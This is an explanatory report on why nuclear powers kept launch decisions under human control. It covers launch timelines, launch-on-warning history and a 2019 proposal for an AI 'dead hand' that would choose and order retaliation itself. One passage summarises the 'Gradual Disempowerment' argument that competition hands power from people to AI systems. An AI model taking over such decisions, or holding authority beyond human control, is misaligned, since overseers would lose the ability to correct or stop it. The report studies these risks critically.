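# Why nuclear powers kept the launch decision in human hands despite pressure for speed

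## How a nuclear launch is ordered and how little time there is

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to fire its nuclear weapons or keep them from firing. Nine states have such weapons. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a single person at the top decides on their use in the United States and Russia, while in India and Pakistan the decision belongs to collective bodies led by the prime minister. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A government that wants to respond before the warheads land has to detect the attack, judge whether it is real, decide, and launch its own missiles within that time. Machines do much of this work, but on the available evidence no state lets a machine give the launch order in normal operation,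 even though a machine would be faster.

### From detection to ignition

The American procedure is the best documented. The president alone holds launch authority, the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. He needs no agreement from Congress or his generals, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the military must transmit and carry out his order. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support him in exercising this authority.

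If Russia fired its long-range missiles, American satellites would pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to the North American air defence command in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), warning teams would then tell their commanders how confident they were that an attack was under way, and about ten minutes after launch, ground radars with a range of 3,000 miles could detect the missiles in mid-flight and estimate where they would land.

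The radars matter because American procedure is to confirm a threat with two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, before treating it as real. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress had called for, add that human analysts also weigh the data against the current international situation. Knight-Boyle points out, however, that the president could hear of the attack and order a launch before the radar data arrived.

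Meanwhile, officers set up a conference over a secure line, adding increasingly senior people until the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring him in immediately. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, the "football", containing a book of strike plans that one former aide compared to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can choose one of these plans, ask for something else, or wait. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives would take longer than the crisis allows.

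If the president decides to fire, he reads a code from a card, the "biscuit", which proves who he is but does not arm the weapons. The Pentagon command centre can send out his order about a minute after he has spoken. The order is an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check it against codes from their own safes. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready about fifteen minutes after the order. Land-based missiles are quicker. They can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can call them back once they are launched. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of fifty missiles and turn their keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the whole squadron, so the other three could refuse without stopping it.

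The idea of a nuclear "button" conflates the authority to order a launch, the decision to order one, and the execution of that order. The US president holds the authority at all times. The decision is the single act of using that authority to order a launch. Execution is everything that follows, and it is carried out by people who have the keys but may not use them on their own authority. The president cannot physically launch the weapons. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and so the president's chief military adviser, wrote to Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication but not in the chain of command.

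Much of the launch sequence is already automated. Saltini and colleagues describe warning systems that raise an alert when sensor readings pass preset thresholds, and software that merges the sensor feeds and calculates each missile's path, target and arrival time. Other programs track which forces are ready, show commanders their options and the consequences, and compose the coded order once a person has decided. In their account, people still check the warning, hold the conference, make the decision, authenticate the order and turn the keys, and no software makes the launch decision. They had to piece parts of this account together from open sources because so much of the system is secret.

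Analysts disagree about how much a person decides inside such a routine. Blair (2007), a former missile launch officer who became the system's best-known critic, called much of the process "quasi-automatic" and likened it to going to war by checklist. Chambers and colleagues argue instead that officials move back and forth between judging the situation and weighing responses, and that a launch is possible but not the default. Their account is persuasive for a crisis that lasts hours or days. But they agree that the president would have only a limited number of minutes in the case Blair had in mind, a massive strike on the missile fields, though they think such a strike is extremely unlikely.

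### Always and never

The designers wanted safeguards as well as speed. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) describes what he calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always fire when the legitimate authority orders it, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thinks he can prevent retaliation has a reason to strike first. They must also never fire by accident or on an order from someone without authority. The military calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control, according to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*.

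The United States pays for airborne command posts and for radio links that should survive a nuclear attack, so that its weapons can always be used when ordered. Other hardware is meant to ensure that they never detonate by accident or without authorization. Warheads contain sensors that block detonation unless they detect the spin, acceleration and change of altitude of a real flight. Some have also carried a permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps the warhead inert until a higher authority releases the code. Feaver explained that progress toward one of these goals tends to undermine the other. For example, a lock that stops a thief can also stop a crew from carrying out a legitimate launch if the headquarters that would send the code has just been destroyed.

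Delegating launch authority involves the same trade-off. A leader can also predelegate it, which means giving someone else the authority in advance, to take effect under stated conditions, for instance if an attack cuts him off. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes predelegation as authorising military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". It prevents an enemy from disarming the country by killing its leader. But it also allows more people to start a war, and Feaver worries that one of them might do so without proper authority or while confused in battle.

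Automating the launch addresses the same fear as predelegation, that the leader will be dead or too slow, but a machine issues the order once set conditions are met, with no further human decision. A general with predelegated authority can examine the evidence, doubt it, telephone someone, or refuse, whereas an automated system only applies conditions chosen beforehand and can't account for anything its designers failed to foresee. Feaver told the senators that a launch sequence with no human in it had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood it to be foolhardy. He offered this as his own judgement and named no leaders or documents.

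Between full automation and full human control there are intermediate arrangements, and the usual vocabulary for them comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the directive distinguishes systems by the part the operator plays:

- **In the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected and authorised.
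- **On the loop:** the machine acts by itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
- **Out of the loop:** once someone has switched it on, the machine selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) applies these terms to nuclear launch. A system with a human in the loop launches only if that person acts, while a system with a human on the loop launches unless that person stops it before ignition. The two therefore produce opposite results when the person does nothing because he is undecided, cut off or dead. The terms can also describe different steps of a launch. If a state let a machine issue the order but left crews to turn the keys, people would be in the loop for the execution but out of it for the decision.

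### The time budget

The half-hour limit applies only if a government means to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American policy also lets the president "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive. But both superpowers built systems for responding faster, and a Soviet general has left precise figures for such a response.

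Varfolomei Korobushin had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated the Soviet land-based missiles, and had answered for its control systems. An American researcher interviewed him in Moscow in December 1992, for the collection that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, prepared for the Pentagon. Placed on a clock that counts down to the first impact, his numbers give this:

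| Time before impact | What happens |
|---|---|
| about 30 min | Satellites detect the American launch |
| about 14 min | Radar confirms where the missiles are heading |
| 14 min to 1 min 13 s | The leaders can deliberate |
| 1 min 13 s | Last moment for the order to leave Moscow (13 seconds to reach every launch site) |
| 1 min | Last moment for the missiles to begin their launch (60 seconds to get ready) |
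| 0 | First warhead lands |

Of the fourteen minutes left after radar confirmation, the machines needed 73 seconds, which left 12 minutes and 47 seconds for the leadership to decide. Korobushin said that the system would work even if the decision took more than ten minutes. The sixteen minutes between the satellite alarm and the radar confirmation were longer still, but most of that was waiting for the missiles to come into radar view, and no reorganisation in Moscow could have shortened it.

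Korobushin recalled that an early Soviet missile took twenty minutes to prepare for launch. Preparation alone would have exceeded the time available by more than six minutes. The Soviet Union did not have missiles that could launch in time until the mid-1970s. By then engineers had cut preparation by nineteen minutes, which left human deliberation as the slowest part of the process.

His figures deserve some caution. The record is a summary from notes, and the speaker was proud of a system he had been responsible for. He also counted only the time up to launch, but a missile must then climb far enough from its base to be safe from the nuclear explosions there. That climb would have taken some of the 12 minutes and 47 seconds.

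The American figures do include the missiles' climb. A declassified 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). By then, infrared satellites, in service from the early 1970s, had extended the warning to nearly thirty minutes, from the fifteen that the first big American radars gave in the early 1960s. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, assured a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes was enough to assess the warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and a good part of the missiles. The Archive's editors, writing about a study from around the same time, judge fifteen minutes hardly enough.

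If missiles take fifteen minutes to arrive and other steps take seven, eight minutes remain for assessment, conference and decision together. With a thirty-minute flight, twenty-three remain. If the president waits for radars to detect the missiles, which today happens about ten minutes after launch, the twenty-three minutes fall to thirteen, almost exactly the Soviet result. His advisers still have to brief him in that time.

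Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely, mostly because they deduct different steps from the same flight time. Lewis, in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, deducts only the launch procedures, which take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. That leaves a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, during which the warning crews must also do their work. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the president's part at less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative deducts both the time needed to establish that the attack is real and the time to get the missiles out, which leaves two or three minutes at best. The estimates differ in how much checking comes before the president is asked, so faster and more reliable checking would give him more time without taking the decision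 from him. Feaver argued for reforms of this kind, which lengthen the time for deliberation while leaving the weapons usable.

A missile launched from a submarine near the coast may arrive in half the time of one launched from Russian territory, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Blair puts the shortest flights at twelve minutes. Minuteman missiles need seven minutes to get clear, so a fifteen-minute flight leaves eight minutes for everything else and a twelve-minute flight leaves five. That time starts when the attacking missile is launched, before anyone has looked at the data. By Korobushin's account, Soviet leaders would have had fourteen minutes left after their radars confirmed an American attack, which is longer than the entire twelve-minute flight. Ronald Reagan, in memoirs quoted by Knight-Boyle, recalled having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on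 a radar scope".

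## The argument that rivalry should have automated the launch decision

Once the Soviet Union had missiles that could launch quickly, human deliberation was the largest item left for a planner to cut. Hardly anyone recommends cutting it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use. But there is a simple argument for expecting it to happen, whether or not anyone likes the result:

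1. An attack could destroy a state's weapons or leaders within minutes.
2. A state that answers too slowly loses its deterrent.
3. Machines can detect an attack and respond to it faster than leaders can.
4. Rivals adopt whatever brings an advantage, or suffer for not adopting it.
5. Therefore the launch decision passes to machines.

### What the argument takes for granted

The danger of sudden destruction is greatest when the attacker targets the leaders. A decapitation strike, meant to kill them or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, needs few warheads, and submarines near the coast can deliver those soonest. This assumes that the attacker can reach everything needed for retaliation, either because the leaders have no deputies in safe places or because the weapons are in known locations.

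The premise about slow answers is stronger than it looks, because a rival's suspicion that the order might not get out in time is enough to weaken deterrence before any war begins. But the premise assumes that a late answer is as bad as none, which is true for missiles in silos that the attack would destroy but not for a submarine that can fire the next day. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, therefore expect the pressure to automate to vary between states. States that trust their ability to retaliate, such as the United States, see little gain in risky automation, while states that fear for it may accept the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite governments' assurances. If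 they are right, automated launch is most likely in the least secure arsenal, which need not be the most advanced one.

A Soviet machine that ordered the launch as soon as radar confirmed the attack would have saved nearly all the time that leaders would otherwise have spent deliberating. Faster detection alone, however, leaves the decision with the leaders. The argument for giving that decision to a machine assumes that it would judge about as well as a leader in a situation that has never occurred. Horowitz and colleagues doubted this in 2019 because fixed rules are rigid and an enemy can fool learning systems with false data. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still counted manipulation by adversaries among the weaknesses of the best AI systems.

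The argument is that states would automate the launch decision even if none of them wanted to, because each would fear that the other would gain by it. An airline can put safety first, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, but armed forces have to balance safety against effectiveness while an opponent does the same. The argument assumes that the advantage of automation outweighs the risk of accidental war, and that states suffer if they hold back.

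Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They imply that a threatened state will look for a way to avoid being too slow. Automating the decision is one way, so the conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that nothing safer or cheaper would achieve the same thing.

Besides saving time, automation might make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and a leader who hands the launch to a machine does something similar. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in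 which Russia invades Estonia in the future and makes various threats to keep NATO from helping. All three groups gave some evidence, though not consistent evidence, that a threat backed by automated launch was more credible or more effective than an explicit threat that people would carry out. The public, but not the politicians, also thought the automated threat was more likely to end in accidental nuclear use.

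These experiments measure how the target of a threat reacts. They don't show whether a leader would hand the launch decision to a machine to get that reaction. The tactic also works only if the other side knows about the machine, so it gives no reason to build one in secret.

### How rivalry could do the selecting

Selection pressure is the tendency of rivalry to spread practices that bring advantage. Such practices can spread because states without them are eliminated, because states imitate rivals that have them, or because states adopt them in anticipation of a war. These three processes work under very different conditions.

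The harshest form of competitive pressure is elimination. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its general case about AI partly on this pressure. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden machine takeover, because machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another. Those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A company that insists on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive, and a country that relies on humans for defence may be at a significant disadvantage against one that gives more power to AI.

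This is easy to believe of companies, because there are many of them, some fail every year, and the survivors' habits spread even if nobody understands why they worked. But there are only nine nuclear-armed states, and none has disappeared because its leaders were too slow to launch. It is also unclear whether a state with a faster launch system would survive a nuclear war well enough for anyone to learn from its example.

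States can copy a rival's military methods without first fighting a war. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, writes that once an adversary has automated and integrated its forces, matching them "can become a forced move". He is writing about armed forces in general, and he treats nuclear command mainly as a source of safeguards. A launch system is harder to copy than a drone because states keep their command systems secret. Its benefits are also hard to observe, since successful deterrence looks the same whatever produced it: no attack comes. A government may therefore know that its rival has automated its launch system but be unable to tell whether the automation helps.

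The remaining possibility is that rivalry works through anticipation. Planners adopt what they expect to need in a war that has never happened, so their choices depend heavily on which war they imagine. A planner who worries about a decapitation strike will want a launch order that can go out without the leader, while one who worries about a false alarm will want a person who can refuse to believe it. The pressure is real in both cases, but it acts through the judgement of officials, who are deciding whether to give up their own power over the launch.

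### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), published that August on the defence website War on the Rocks, made the most explicit nuclear version of the argument. Lowther and McGiffin, two specialists with careers in nuclear affairs, took their title from the nickname of Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system. They described a shrinking of warning time, which they called attack-time compression. Missiles had already cut the warning from the hours a bomber took to half an hour or less. They quoted an engineer's estimate that the coming hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact.

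Their remedy was for the president to decide in advance which response should follow which kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the fitting response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019) observed in *Strangelove redux* that the system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before firing.

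The six-minute figure only partly supports the proposal. Minuteman missiles need about seven minutes to get clear, so even an instant machine decision could not save them from a weapon that reached their silos in six. The machine could still get the order out before Washington was hit.

Lowther and McGiffin hedged a good deal. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, that AI was "no panacea", and that its failures were numerous. They also listed three other ways out:

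- **A robust second strike.** The United States could put missiles on roads and railways, absorb an attack and then answer it.
- **Pre-emption.** It could strike first on intelligence that an attack was coming.
- **Equal danger.** It could place its own fast missiles near its rivals, so that they too would have little time and might agree to arms control.

They said their main concern was not which option the country chose. Field nevertheless thought they clearly favoured the AI, and the title makes that hard to dispute.

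Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave an official answer within weeks. He told an audience that they would find no stronger proponent of AI in the department than him, but when asked about a dead hand, he said, "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). His centre had no part in modernising nuclear command, so this was a senior official's opinion more than a statement of nuclear policy. He also cited the immaturity of the technology, a reason that could stop applying as the technology improves.

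O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the new Russian weapons had changed little. The Avangard, a manoeuvring glider, is slower over a long path than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives leaders more warning but less information about where it is heading. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but could hardly attack Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a danger, but have been for decades. He thought Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past missile defences.

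O'Brien also questioned whether a machine could do the job. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that plays the board game Go better than any human. O'Brien replied that a Go program always has the position of every stone, while in a nuclear crisis an enemy floods the sensors with false data before fighting starts, then attacks the sensors and communication lines. If the designers make the system tolerant enough to work with missing data, it is unclear how it still solves the problem they built it for. He preferred mobile command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. This part of his reply does not depend on the Russian weapons being slow, and better AI would not fully answer it, since even a more capable system can't get data from a destroyed sensor.

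Michael Horowitz, an author of the two studies cited above, told Field that designers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated data, because there have been no nuclear missile exchanges to learn from. People also tend to trust automated systems too much. But his main objection was that the United States did not need a dead hand. A country that is sure it can retaliate later can tolerate some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin had already noted that this position requires somebody to suffer the first strike. That is a serious moral objection to waiting, but a weaker argument for automation, because firing back sooner does not stop warheads already in flight.

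Reiner and Wehsener (2019) argued in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that America's adversaries were probably adding AI to their command systems, and that this called for some response, but not for a dead hand. They identified about 99 of the American system's 200 or more components from open sources, and judged that some 39 percent of these could plausibly use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The candidates included signal processing and voice and data communications. Competition could therefore put a great deal of AI around the launch decision without automating the decision itself. They also expected defence contractors to install AI wherever they could because it was profitable, which would spread AI through the system even if rivals did nothing.

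In October, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had misrepresented the article and condemned it as heresy. He replied that AI had been one of four options, that its limits might not last, and that people also make mistakes under stress. He then restated the argument from rivalry more bluntly. Competition with Russia and China, which he called "unencumbered by Western values", might force the United States to adopt what its leaders now ruled out, because "fear and self-interest trump morality". This argument for acting in anticipation of rivals depends mostly on a forecast of what they will do. Apart from Perimeter, the two articles cite no Russian or Chinese system for automated launch, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even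 less willing than elected ones to hand such decisions to anyone else.

### A scale for the historical cases

Both sides in that exchange used "dead hand" loosely, and historical systems are just as easy to mislabel. Two questions help classify each system: who or what gives the launch order, and what happens if nobody acts during the attack.

| Step | What the state does | Who or what gives the order | If no person acts during the attack |
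|---|---|---|---|
| Faster human decision | Improves warning and communications, prepares plans, readies missiles | The usual leader | No launch |
| Delegation | Passes launch authority to someone else, possibly in advance | Another person | No launch |
| Conditional automation | Lets a machine take over part of the decision, after leaders switch it on or up to a last step that a person takes | Machine and people between them | Depends on what the people still have to do |
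| Full automation | Keeps a machine permanently ready to order a launch when set conditions are met | The machine | Launch |

The scale covers only the launch order, so a state could automate all its warning sensors and still rely on a faster human decision. In its strict form, the argument from rivalry predicts full automation. If leaders instead sped up human decisions or delegated launch authority, that would be evidence that they felt the pressure for speed and met it by other means.

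Lowther and McGiffin's AI system would count as full automation if it were always on, because the machine would determine that a certain kind of attack was under way. They could reply that the president had still made the decision in advance, but he would have decided only how to respond to such an attack.

A person can also have less influence over a decision than their formal role suggests. In the Iraq War of 2003, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had the final say on firing, but they shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed the output of their automated radar systems. Horowitz and colleagues cite Army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In judging human control of a nuclear system, it therefore matters whether the people who must approve a launch have ever overruled the machine, as well as whether the rules require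 their approval.

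## Launch on warning: deciding before the warheads land

On the scale above, launch on warning is one of the faster human decisions. A person still has to give the order, and the missiles leave in the minutes between the first alarm and the first explosion. The policy appealed to planners because it promised to save missiles in silos without taking the launch decision away from leaders. Critics have answered that a decision made in a few minutes, from sensor readings alone, is hardly a human decision at all.

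### Four moments to fire

A state that expects or suffers a nuclear attack can fire at four moments. The longer it waits, the better its evidence and the fewer weapons it has left.

| Posture | Soviet term | What the leaders know when they give the order | If they are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | | Intelligence suggests that an attack is coming | They start the war |
| Launch on warning | *vstrechnyy udar* ("meeting strike") | Sensors report missiles in flight | They start the war |
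| Launch under attack | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* ("retaliatory-meeting strike") | The first warheads have exploded and more are coming | No explosions follow the alarm, so they do not fire |
| Ride-out retaliation | *otvetnyy udar* ("retaliatory strike") | The attack has landed | No attack lands, so they do not fire |

The Soviet terms follow the usage of Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s and took part in many decisions about nuclear forces. A "meeting" launch happens before impact, and a "retaliatory" launch happens after it. The term combining the two describes a launch when some warheads have landed and others are still in flight. Many other writers use the combined term for launch on warning, which causes confusion later.

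American usage is also inconsistent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, defined launch under attack as a launch after warning and "prior to first impact", which this report calls launch on warning. Blair, as reported by the National Security Archive, found a narrower meaning in the instructions for predelegation. Commanders acting on authority given in advance had to wait for confirmation of the attack, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called that delayed response launch under attack. The American documents discussed below usually use the term as the Joint Chiefs did.

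Pre-emption came first. The first joint American war plan, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, included both pre-emptive and retaliatory strikes. But pre-emption depends on spotting the enemy's preparations and reading them correctly, and it works only if the strike destroys nearly everything. In September 1963 Kennedy heard a briefing on a study of the losses that the Soviet reply to an American first strike would cause. Its estimates of American casualties reached 30 million. He concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us", though the option stayed in the plans. Launch on warning doesn't require guessing the enemy's intentions, because the attack is already on its way when the sensors detect it.

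### What remains of the decision

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains why the superpowers found launch on warning attractive. An enemy who targets missile silos must consider that the missiles may be launched before its warheads arrive, so retaliation looks certain. The posture also reduces the temptation to strike first, since even the most vulnerable missiles can escape destruction.

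The drawback of launching on warning is that leaders must act on the early-warning system alone, and their staff must organise everything for a quick decision. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, compares a false alarm with an attempt at unauthorised launch. Designers can foresee and block an unauthorised launch because it departs from the normal sequence. A false alarm sets off the same sequence as a real attack, so the officers, computers and leaders all do what they would do in a war, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake.

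The leaders can still disbelieve the alarm or decide to wait. A president who refuses to fire may lose the missiles in the silos, but he keeps the submarines at sea. If he launches on warning, he commits himself before seeing a nuclear explosion, the one piece of evidence that a faulty sensor cannot produce.

### Five decades of American argument

In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on the president's science advisory committee, told Eisenhower that once sensors could detect Soviet missiles taking off, American ones could "be fired before they are destroyed". The National Security Council's planning board had doubts the following year. According to *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), the board gave weight to the fact that bombers could be recalled but missiles could not. Strategic Air Command could send its bombers off on warning to wait near the Arctic Circle for an order to attack or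 turn back. The board wanted a reliable network of bomb alarms that would report actual hits, an approach that amounts to launch under attack.

Robert McNamara had told a senator that fifteen minutes of warning was enough to get forces off the ground, but he appears to have loathed the idea of launching on warning. When General Bernard Schriever argued for infrared warning satellites because they would make it possible, McNamara was "furious", according to a man who was in the room. He said that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary of defense and Kennedy was president, even if that took 10,000 Minuteman missiles. That remark rests on one later recollection. His decision to reject the satellites in August 1962 is better documented, and one of his reasons was that hardened silos had made early warning less important. He was willing to pay for missiles that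 could survive an attack so that nobody would have to rush the decision to launch.

Strategic Air Command, by contrast, saw a military case for firing on warning. In 1968 its planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from flying out. The command's own history describes firing on warning as "the best military answer" to this threat, but "politically unacceptable". The Archive's editors suppose the objection was to losing presidential control. The planners hoped it would weaken as warning systems improved and the national leadership adopted more "streamlined" procedures. They would also have had to change safety rules and the crews' checklists. This is fairly direct evidence of pressure for speed, since the officers responsible for the missiles wanted a faster launch but expected politicians to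 refuse it for the time being.

Views on launch on warning did not divide neatly between hawks and doves. In 1969 opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested it as another way to protect the missiles, and Nixon's staff prepared to dismiss it as "dangerous and irresponsible" because the sensors gave so many false reports. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a hawkish official then on the arms-control delegation, saw three choices if Soviet missiles became accurate enough to destroy the silos: acquire a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. He did not list automating the launch. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis, but admitted the country might be forced into it.

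Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, made the argument that eventually prevailed. He reasoned that if the United States could launch on unambiguous warning, no Soviet planner could count on destroying the Minuteman missiles in their silos, and an attack would become "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He wanted the capability without necessarily wanting a doctrine that committed anyone to use it, which would leave the Soviets unsure whether the United States would launch. K. Wayne Smith, of the National Security Council staff, objected that the posture might lead one side or the other to act too soon in a crisis.

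By 1975, it was often argued that the United States gained from keeping the Soviets unsure whether it would launch on warning. The RAND study that timed the Minuteman launch recommended developing the capability but not announcing it. Its analysts did not think the missiles were important enough to justify relying on "such an awesome commitment" for their survival. At a National Security Council meeting that December, the arms-control director, Fred Iklé, called launch on warning "accident prone". Henry Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, did not think it was a disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets". The Air Force proposed launching a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite signal to show that it could be done, but the deputy secretary of defense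 cancelled the plan.

Brown became Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, and on 1 October 1979 a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the war plan. His own analysts had been lukewarm about it, writing in 1978 that the president could decide within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They said that to have confidence in the tactic, the government would need a way to pass authority quickly to a surviving, well-briefed official if it lost contact with the president, and all his potential successors would need to know the warning systems thoroughly. Brown approved the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, and said it could not replace efforts to make the missiles less vulnerable.

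William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, wanted the option withdrawn. In a memorandum that autumn he wrote that the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that the land-based missiles were being attacked. He also objected that many of the plan's targets were Soviet silos that would be empty by the time the American warheads arrived, and that if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first would destroy many of the warheads in the second. Better sensors would have addressed only his first objection, since the other two applied even if the attack was real. The memorandum probably never got past Odom's superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski. During the 1980s planners enlarged the option to include bombers and submarines.

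Launch on warning also could not work where the pressure for speed was greatest. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts examined a submarine missile attack on the American command system and found that the system would come under attack only three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The Reagan administration responded by trying to improve the command and communications network. This suggests that rivalry alone was not enough to automate the launch, since the finding should otherwise have produced at least a serious proposal to do so.

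Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It also said that Soviet planners must remain in "strong uncertainty" about how the country would respond. Bombers, which could be called back, had to be ready to take off as soon as warning of an attack came. The directive combined Brown's argument about doubt with the planning board's earlier distinction between weapons that can be recalled and those that cannot.

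Later presidents criticised the arrangement but kept it. George W. Bush, campaigning in May 2000, called the capacity for a quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" and said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks. Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack in planning. The Archive suggests that neither man wanted a fight with the Pentagon. Defence legislation from 1996, Burr notes, had also barred the executive from taking the missile force off alert on its own. According to a policy document that Podvig quoted in 2006, the United States "does not rely on" launch on warning or launch under attack for a credible deterrent, but the ability to do either "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes".

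None of the officials in these papers proposed letting a machine fire the missiles, but the declassified record is incomplete. Even the date when planners believed they had a working launch-on-warning capability is still secret.

### The lawsuit over delegation to a computer

In February 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, sued the American secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger. The stationing of cruise missiles in Johnson's home town prompted the suit. He asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime, arguing that the time for a response had become too short for the president or anyone acting for him to exercise competent judgement. He also argued that the posture took away Congress's power to declare war and handed the president's command of the armed forces to a computer.

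A district judge dismissed the case that July. A year later three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). The government's lawyer, John Penrose, made little effort to defend the posture. He said the issue was whether a court should consider it at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some matters to the president and Congress. When he suggested that a nuclear launch would be a limited military action, at least in time, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone".

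One of the judges put Johnson's theory more starkly than his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, had. The judge said that, under the theory, a computer would make the decision to strike without any human taking part, so setting up such a system would amount to declaring war in advance. Penrose doubted that this was the theory. Brisson said that congressional approval could resolve the objection about declaring war, but that no approval could resolve the objection to delegating the decision to a machine.

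The court never examined whether the launch had already become automatic, so the case doesn't show that it had. At that stage of a lawsuit, judges take the facts in the complaint as true, and the government had not yet answered them. Johnson did not intend to call military witnesses about their orders. When the judges pressed Brisson on whether the capability existed or was only under development, her answers wavered. The launch procedure described earlier counts against the claim that the launch was literally automatic. Johnson's point about time is harder to dismiss. Half an hour of warning leaves a little time for judgement, whereas the three and a half minutes in the 1981 study left none. According to that study, though, the president would not have managed to launch on warning in that time either.

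### The Soviet sequence

Soviet leaders had less time than American ones because of geography. Podvig calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact, because its radars stood far forward and Russian submarines did not patrol close to the American coast. American submarines could fire from near Russian waters, and their missiles could arrive in fifteen minutes or less. Russian radars also stood much closer to the likely targets. Moscow might not detect an attack until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation from two kinds of sensor until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even ten.

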